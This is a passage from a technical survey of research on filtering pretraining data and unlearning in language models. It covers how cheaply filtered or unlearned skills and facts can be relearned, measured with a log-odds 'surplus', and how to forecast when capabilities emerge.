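Marosi and Antal found that they could predict the relearning cost from a fully trained model of the same size and background loss. Let *p* be that model's score on the skill and *p** the level that the filtered model has to reach. The surplus is the difference between their log odds:

*s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p** / (1 − *p**))

One unit on this scale is a logit, and gaining one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the required level is 60% and the fully trained model scores 82%, the surplus is 1.52 − 0.41 = 1.1 logits. The surplus measures how far above the required level the model would be if it had trained on the skill all along, so it does not depend on the filtered model's own score. Marosi and Antal also use the term "logit distance" for the surplus with its sign reversed.

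When the surplus is positive, the relearning cost is approximately

cost = *A* × 10^(−*bs*)

They fitted *A* and *b* to 312 runs with models of up to 431 million parameters. The rate *b* was 1.12 for replies to check, 0.91 for choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in web text, and 0.59 for closing rings in molecular strings. Each logit of surplus therefore cut the cost about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in molecules:

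| Skill | No surplus | One logit | Two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to check | 30% | 2.2% | 0.17% |
| Verb forms in web text | 24% | 3.0% | 0.36% |
| Closing rings in molecules | 38% | 9.8% | 2.5% |

Individual chess runs typically fell within a factor of 1.8 of the fitted line. Othello's passing rule didn't fit the pattern, because models usually learned it within about eight steps regardless of their surplus.

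A negative surplus means that even a fully trained model with the same background loss would not have reached the level. The filtered model then needs ordinary training to make the missing general progress first, which adds to the data needed to restore the skill.

As training continues, the fully trained model improves and the filtered model falls further behind it. But the filtered model also needs less retraining data to reach any fixed level of performance.

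### Why a low score is a poor guide

A filtered model's score changes much less than its relearning cost. For the 64-million-parameter chess model, the figures were approximately:

| Training before the replies returned | Probability on legal moves in check | Surplus in logits | Relearning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 million tokens | 28% | 0.06 | 10.9% |
| 193 million tokens | 36% | 0.97 | 0.90% |
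| 644 million tokens | 44% | 1.97 | 0.25% |

Between the first row and the last, the score rose by 16 percentage points and the amount of data needed to relearn the skill fell 44-fold. Within one training run, small changes in score at least go in the right direction, but differences in score between runs were almost useless for predicting which model would need less data. Marosi and Antal compared same-domain pairs from 207 runs in which the model scored close to the level of one that had never practised the skill. The higher-scoring model needed less data in 53% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Logit distance ordered 85% of pairs correctly.

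A model that scores near the floor on a skill may have most of what it needs to learn that skill, or very little. The molecular model that scored almost zero on closing rings, for instance, learned much of the skill in only two gradient steps. If a safety test consists only of questions, a filtered model that would take a day to retrain could therefore get the same result as one that would take a month.

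Calculating the surplus requires a fully trained model for comparison, and a developer who filters the data may not have one. Background loss is easier to measure because it needs no second model, and it ordered 77% of the pairs correctly.

### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

Marosi and Antal also trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text without letting them practice naming countries' capitals. They excluded a capital from the loss when it came within 128 tokens after its country. They then restored these targets to the loss at six checkpoints in each of two runs, and trained until the model gave the right capital a probability of 20%. Fully trained models reached 33% and 39% by the end of training.

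From the last checkpoint, one run relearned the skill with 1.8% of the tokens a new model needed and the other with 1.1%, or about 30 million and 18 million tokens of web text. From the two checkpoints before that, relearning took between 11% and 22%. From the three earliest, neither run reached the level within 592 million tokens, more than a third of what a new model needed.

The model needed 12 times as much data to learn capitals assigned to the wrong countries as to learn the correct ones when training started from the last checkpoint of one run, but only 1.3 times as much when it started from scratch. So the model had already learned something about which capital belongs to which country by that checkpoint, even though a capital looks like an arbitrary fact. It could have learned this from sentences that name the capital before the country, or from pages that mention the two further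 apart.

For a test with whole documents, they filtered out about 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the tokens that require knowledge of Rust, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training on ordinary web text, of which only 0.22% was about Rust:

| Share of the gap closed | Web text after the return | Rust tokens in that text | Relearning cost | Cost in Rust tokens, including those the filter missed |
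|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million tokens | 21,000 | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million tokens | 89,000 | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million tokens | 760,000 | 13% | 18% |

At 1,000 tokens per document, half the gap closed after about 21 Rust documents. But the model had already trained on about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed, or another 259 documents. The saving is much smaller when these tokens are included, as they are in the last column.

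Missed documents can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained 12 smaller models without any documents labeled as being about Rust, astronomy or Chinese. Eleven of the models still closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the relevant tokens that a new model needed.

The 7-billion-parameter model regained Rust's vocabulary long before it could write Rust programs. Before Rust text returned to the training data, 18% of the short functions it wrote compiled. The rate stayed between 16% and 20% for the next 126 million tokens, well after three quarters of the vocabulary gap had closed. It reached 37% after 500 million tokens, when the unfiltered model's rate was 41%. The small amount of data needed to close half the vocabulary gap is therefore a poor estimate of the data needed to restore a practical skill. The 7-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

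### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or a particular skill. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to raise its loss on the unwanted material instead of lowering it. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal states towards a random direction when it processes that material.

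Marosi and Antal applied both methods to chess models that could reply to check. In a third group, they removed the skill by continuing training without practice at it. Never-trained models that started with the same probability of legal moves needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the three groups to reach the required level.

Some of the unlearned models recovered without any data on the skill. When ordinary chess training resumed, with the replies to check still excluded from the loss, the models unlearned by gradient ascent returned to 81% to 91% competence within 12 steps. Models never trained on the skill gained less than three points. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not improve, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

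Filtering had a smaller advantage for some other skills. For molecular strings, models never trained on the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as models that had learned it and then had it removed. For verb forms in web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, but the other models had lost only part of that skill.

Examples that a filter misses also make the filtered skill easier to restore. Small chess models whose training data kept 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models whose data kept none. A miss rate that seems harmless in a test of knowledge may therefore reduce the filter's protection considerably.

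Rathi and Radford compared filtering with representation misdirection, an unlearning method, in medicine. They fine-tuned each model until its loss on medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, three times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The unlearned model needed the fewest tokens even though it started with a much higher loss on medical text, so this is another case where a poor score did not mean the skill was hard to restore.

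In a smaller experiment, reported in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. After representation misdirection, 13 million tokens of biology restored the original loss. After document filtering, it took 85 million, or 92 million with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It also took 92 million after a method that confines biology to a reserved set of parameters during training and then deletes those parameters.

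Document filtering therefore had about a sevenfold advantage over unlearning in one study and a 1.5-fold advantage in the other. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Rathi and Radford used the larger model and found that the advantage grows with size. The strength of the filter and the unlearning probably matters more.

### What unlearning leaves in the parameters

An unlearned model that relearns facts quickly may have kept the information, or it may be capable enough to learn it again quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did,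 so the retraining can't teach the missing answers. If the model gives them, they must have still been in its parameters.

With Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, retraining restored accuracy on the remaining facts to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. A control model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays correctly answered at most 31% of the multiple-choice questions on the remaining birthdays after retraining. The unlearning methods had therefore hidden most of the pretrained facts without removing them.

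The results were different for facts that the researchers had taught by fine-tuning. After unlearning invented birthdays, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy with two of the three methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in two models that process images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first epoch of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. Many tests of unlearning add facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them, so they probably overestimate how well the methods work on knowledge from pretraining.

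Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that can't be inferred from each other, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where practicing one part also teaches the rest. For skills, the best available baseline is a never-trained model, as in the chess experiments.

### Facts seen more often are harder to unlearn

Pretraining usually repeats a fact many more times than fine-tuning does, which may partly explain why pretrained facts are harder to remove. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested the effect of repetition with 10,000 synthetic biographies. One group of biographies was ten times as common as the others, and training ran for 100 epochs, which comes to roughly 1,000 exposures for each person in the common group and 100 for everyone else.

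They then used gradient ascent on questions about where people worked. The smallest model's accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both the common and the rare groups. But when given the beginning of a biography to continue, the model was still about 20 percentage points more accurate for the common group than for the rare one. Larger models also failed the questions but kept more of the biographies, so a test using only questions would have overestimated the unlearning most in the largest models.

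The common biographies also appeared in more wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. Training the model to answer "I don't know" hardly affected either group, and the model's accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98%.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, such as capitals and who wrote which books. The model lost rare facts faster and more completely than common ones, which appeared at least 100 times as often in its training data. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports that how strongly a model has memorized an example only weakly predicts how hard the example is to unlearn if the model trained on it once, but predicts it better if the model trained on it repeatedly.

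### Why some filtered models resist fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining did. This seems to contradict the finding that models relearn capitals and Rust with little training.

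Marosi and Antal point out that 305 million tokens is only 0.055% of the 550 billion those models had trained on, while the Rust model's further training went up to 13% of its original total. These shares are not directly comparable, because all of the biology tokens were about the filtered subject, but only about 1.1 million of the Rust model's 500 million further tokens were about Rust.

A fairer comparison is between the amount of returned text and the amount of text on the same subject in the unfiltered corpus. The two-stage biology filter flagged about 3.9 million pretraining documents. If these were of average length, they contained nearly 5 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning used about 6% of that number. For Rust, the figure is 13%. By this measure, the two experiments differ by only about a factor of two, although half of the biology tokens came from a second pass over the same papers.

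Returning 6% of the Rust text closed more than three quarters of the Rust model's gap in vocabulary, but less than half of its gap in compiling programs. Limited recovery in biology is therefore less surprising than comparing 0.055% with 13% suggests. The amount of data needed also depends on the required skill level. Matching an unfiltered model with the same background loss corresponds to a surplus of zero, where the fitted data requirement is 24% to 38%.

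It's harder to explain why Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up so quickly. They matched the unfiltered models' loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on less than 0.2% as many tokens as in pretraining. But the models were pretrained on web pages and fine-tuned on medical papers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how such papers are written, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, where training on some scientific papers made others easier to predict. Testing the models on medical questions after fine-tuning would show how much knowledge they had gained.

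The evidence also conflicts on whether larger filtered models are easier to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer tokens as a share of pretraining, and that this share fell fastest for unlearned models. In Marosi and Antal's fits, the data needed at a given surplus also fell, by a further factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in model size, but their smaller models trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese showed no such trend. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), the share grew with model size, perhaps because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

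## Predicting when a skill will appear

Developers want to predict the size or point in training at which a model will acquire a skill. They can already forecast the model's total loss, which falls smoothly as a power of model size, data and compute. But total loss is an average over all tokens, so rare material hardly affects it. Suppose a model learns enough from the 500 clock documents to lower its loss on them by one nat per token. Those documents make up 0.00005% of the corpus of 10¹² tokens, so the average loss falls by 0.0000005 nats, which is too little to notice.

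Lu and Zhang give a formula for how much the average can hide. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of facts that appear 2^*x* times in training, and let ℒ(*x*) be the model's loss on them. Suppose that 4-bit training delays learning, so that the model knows a fact it has seen 2^*x* times only as well as it would otherwise know one seen 2^(*x* − δ) times. The average loss on facts then rises by

Σ *q*(*x*) 2^*x* [ℒ(*x* − δ) − ℒ(*x*)] ÷ Σ *q*(*x*) 2^*x*

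The factor 2^*x* is included because common facts also appear more often in the test text. In the biography-only corpus, people who appeared one, two or four times were a third of everyone but had only 7/511, or 1.4%, of the weight. Even if 4-bit training raised the loss on their facts by 0.75, the average loss would rise by only about 0.01.

A drop in loss can also overstate how much faster a model learns a skill. Lu and Zhang adapted a published method for making 4-bit training more accurate. Their version closed 60% of the gap in loss but removed only 42% of the extra exposures. In web text it removed about an eighth of them, though that estimate is very uncertain.

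### How a forecast for rare facts has held up

Kandpal and colleagues tried to forecast how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. They took questions with fewer than 100 counted documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. The points lay close to a straight line. Extending this line, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong question-answering system. That is over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵ instead.)

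Tests of later models confirm that size matters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from those that a model with 0.5 billion parameters can answer to those that Gemini 3.1 Pro missed. Among the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Any advantage of newer models over older ones of the same size was small enough to be chance. The selection of questions favours a steady rise with size, because Li excluded the roughly 15% that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one missed.

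However, the figure of 10¹⁸ looks much too high. Within a single tier, Li's scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and a straight line through the flat beginning of such a curve greatly overestimates the size needed. On the sixth tier, models of known size gained 7.7 points per tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5%. Extending that trend to 67% gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters. GPT-5.5 scores 67%, and although OpenAI has not disclosed its size, nobody could train a model that large.

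This comparison exaggerates the error somewhat, because the sixth tier consists of questions that one of the largest open models got wrong. Models can also improve without additional parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the same tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4% when it reasoned before answering. The hardest tier is still difficult for every model, with top scores of 22% to 28%, including some lucky guesses.

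Another test of obscure knowledge also shows rapid progress. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, reported that the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones on its hard factual questions. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly on the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Neither this test nor Li's uses Kandpal and colleagues' questions, so neither measures exactly how far off the forecast was.

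Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1's score for right answers minus wrong ones was 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Developers can change how often a model guesses without changing what it knows. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate.

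If an evaluator counts only correct answers, a model that refuses more often can also appear to have learned less than it has. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% on Li's questions, while Opus 4.6 had scored 73.5%, and Li attributes the decline mostly to more frequent refusals.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval, which means searching for relevant text and adding it to the prompt, can supply a rare fact without a larger model. Kandpal and colleagues used the search algorithm BM25 to add three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question. This improved GPT-Neo models' answers regardless of how many training documents covered the fact, and helped most with the rarest facts. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, so the answers still depended a little on how often a fact appeared in training.

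Recent models also score much higher on a test that allows search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8% on factual questions without search and 77.7% on the search test. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two tests use different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search alone.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Searching documents from a model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model access to text it had already trained on. Searching a collection with only one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed.

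A model with search can answer a question about a fact that appears in only one document, provided that the search finds the document and the model can use it. For such questions, the number of times the model saw the fact in pretraining matters much less, so a forecast made for a model without search can greatly underestimate how well the same model will do with search.

### From small models to large ones

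Experiments on small models can accurately predict how much a shortage of examples will delay a skill in a larger model. Marosi and Antal define a skill's onset as the background loss at which a model's competence first reaches a set level. In chess models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping only 10% of the replies to check in the training data delayed onset by 0.29 to 0.49 nats. The delay changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in model size.

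Because the delay was stable, they could measure it in small models and apply it to large ones. They trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, keeping different fractions of the targets for several skills, including capitals and verb forms. They fitted how onset shifted with the fraction kept, then used the fit to predict the shifts for six skills in 7-billion-parameter models. The predictions were off by an average of 0.058 nats. If background loss is about 3 nats and falls as compute to the power of −0.05, this error means misjudging the required compute by a factor of about 1.5.

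The method predicts the delay, but a developer also needs to know when the skill would have appeared without filtering. Marosi and Antal took this from the learning curve of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of the skill's targets. A developer who filters the data from the start has no such curve, and training a second large model on unfiltered data would be expensive and might create the dangerous model the filter was meant to prevent. The developer could estimate the curve from small unfiltered models, but that would add an error that the figure of 0.058 nats doesn't include.

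The prediction also works only if the small models learn the skill. Marosi and Antal fitted the delays at competence levels between 0.3 and 0.7, and a model that has learned nothing never reaches those levels. Gu and colleagues found that models below a critical size recalled almost nothing, and they warn that tests of small models on a small domain "may provide little to no predictive signal" about larger ones. A developer who tested only the small models could wrongly conclude that a larger model would also fail to learn from the data.

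One possible solution is to make the documents more common in the small models' training data until the models learn from them. Repeating this at several sizes would show how the threshold frequency falls as models grow, and the developer could extend that trend to the real frequency. With the figures from Gu and colleagues, a 70-million-parameter model needs a fact to appear about once in 100 million tokens, and the threshold falls as model size to the power of 1.15. If each of the 500 clock documents states the same fact once in 10¹² tokens, the fact appears once in 2 billion tokens, or 20 times less often. The required size is then

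70 million × 20^(1/1.15) ≈ 950 million parameters

For the corpus of 10¹³ tokens, the model would need about 7 billion parameters. These are rough estimates for an arbitrary fact. A skill could appear in a smaller model if the rest of the corpus helps teach it, and models of any of these sizes might not learn a fact that appears too few times.

Chance also affects when a skill appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested ten versions of each size of Pythia model, each trained from a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. This ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten versions learned it, and larger models usually learned it earlier. A forecast from one small run could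 therefore be wrong because of its seed.

### Loss thresholds and the dispute over metrics

Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly as models improve. Wei, Tay and colleagues defined emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and concluded that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating from smaller models. But size is a poor measure of progress, because a small model trained on more data can outperform a larger one.

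Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss had similar scores, regardless of their size or the number of tokens they had trained on. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores began to rise above chance only once the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

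Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that the model gets each right with probability *p*, and that the answer counts only if all ten are right. The score is then *p*¹⁰:

| Probability for each token | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
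| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The probability a model gives each correct token can rise steadily while its score stays near zero and then increases sharply. On this view, an evaluator could predict the skill before the score rises by measuring the probability of the right answer.

This explains some jumps but not all. Du and colleagues repeated two of the exam tests using the probability of the correct option, which also began to improve only after the loss had passed a threshold. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found the same on two multiple-choice tests. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the loss on biographies jumped, and so did the accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, while others are real transitions.

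If the metric argument is right, a model learns a skill with few examples gradually, but an all-or-nothing score hides the progress. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that each exposure slightly raises the probability of the right answer. But under the capacity theory, even this probability will stay low if the examples are rarer than the threshold frequency for the model's size. Chang and colleagues used models with billions of parameters, and the facts they inserted may have been frequent enough to exceed the threshold for models of that size.

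Under loss indexing, a skill should appear at about the same total loss in models of any size trained on the same corpus. If the corpus contains fewer examples of the skill, it will appear at a lower loss, as it did in the chess models. Removing a few hundred documents hardly changes the total loss but could change the loss at which the skill appears, so a threshold measured on one corpus may not apply to a filtered version of it. Du and colleagues caution that pretraining loss is an average over documents with different losses, and that a model's loss on a question may depend on other factors if training contained nothing similar.

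### Measurements that change before the score

Before training begins, an evaluator can count the relevant documents to help predict what a model will recall. Counts are especially helpful when combined with the model's size, as in the formula of Smith and colleagues. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations. Li also notes that results can differ greatly between two researchers with similar citation counts. A low count is therefore a reason to expect a skill to appear later, but it does not prove that a model will lack the skill, especially since most counts miss paraphrases and related material.

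During training, the probability a model assigns to the right answer can show progress before the model gives that answer. Multiple-choice questions can also show progress early, because a model may pick out a right answer that it can't yet produce on its own. In *LUMOS* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly about things that appeared only once in its corpus, and one with 32 billion answered 68% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states also detected knowledge that the models did not reliably express. Some of the right answers may have come from ruling out unlikely options, so evaluators should also test the model on similar questions about things it has never seen.

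A skill may be close to appearing even when its probability is low, as Marosi and Antal found with closing rings in molecules. Light fine-tuning can reveal how close it is.

Snell and colleagues turned fine-tuning into a method of forecasting. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models on different amounts of data for a task and found that more data let weaker checkpoints perform above chance. They describe the score of a checkpoint with pretraining loss *L* as

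score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score before the skill appears, *E* is the loss at which it begins to improve, and *A* is how quickly it then rises. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the starting point is

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

They fitted *k*, α and *C* together with *A* and *B*, then reduced *D* to the few examples in a few-shot prompt to predict the loss at which a model should show the skill without fine-tuning. On four standard tests, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the skill actually appeared. In some cases, the predictions were accurate for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the models used to make them.

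The most informative fine-tuning sets often had only a few hundred examples, so the method is practical for many skills. But it needs at least some current models to rise above chance after fine-tuning. The four tests also cover broad abilities, such as arithmetic and common sense. For a skill with few pretraining examples, the fine-tuning data could teach most of what the test measures. A permuted rule, like the one in the chess experiments, would help separate what the model learned from fine-tuning from what it already knew. Logit distance is also a much better guide than the score to how easily someone could restore a filtered skill.

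Some skills have a known precursor inside the model, such as a simpler mechanism that they build on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used these precursors to predict when skills would appear in small transformers. Across 80 runs, a skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which its precursor did, so a skill whose precursor appeared at step 10,000 would appear at about step 11,900. In four sets of tests, 39 of 40 skills appeared within the predicted interval. The final version of the method gave no false alarms in 33 runs designed to cause them, although a simpler version failed when the precursor was useful for a different task. Loss curves could indicate which runs would learn a skill sooner, but gave no advance warning. The method has not been shown to work for the largest models, and it can't yet predict skills with no known precursor, such as clock repair.
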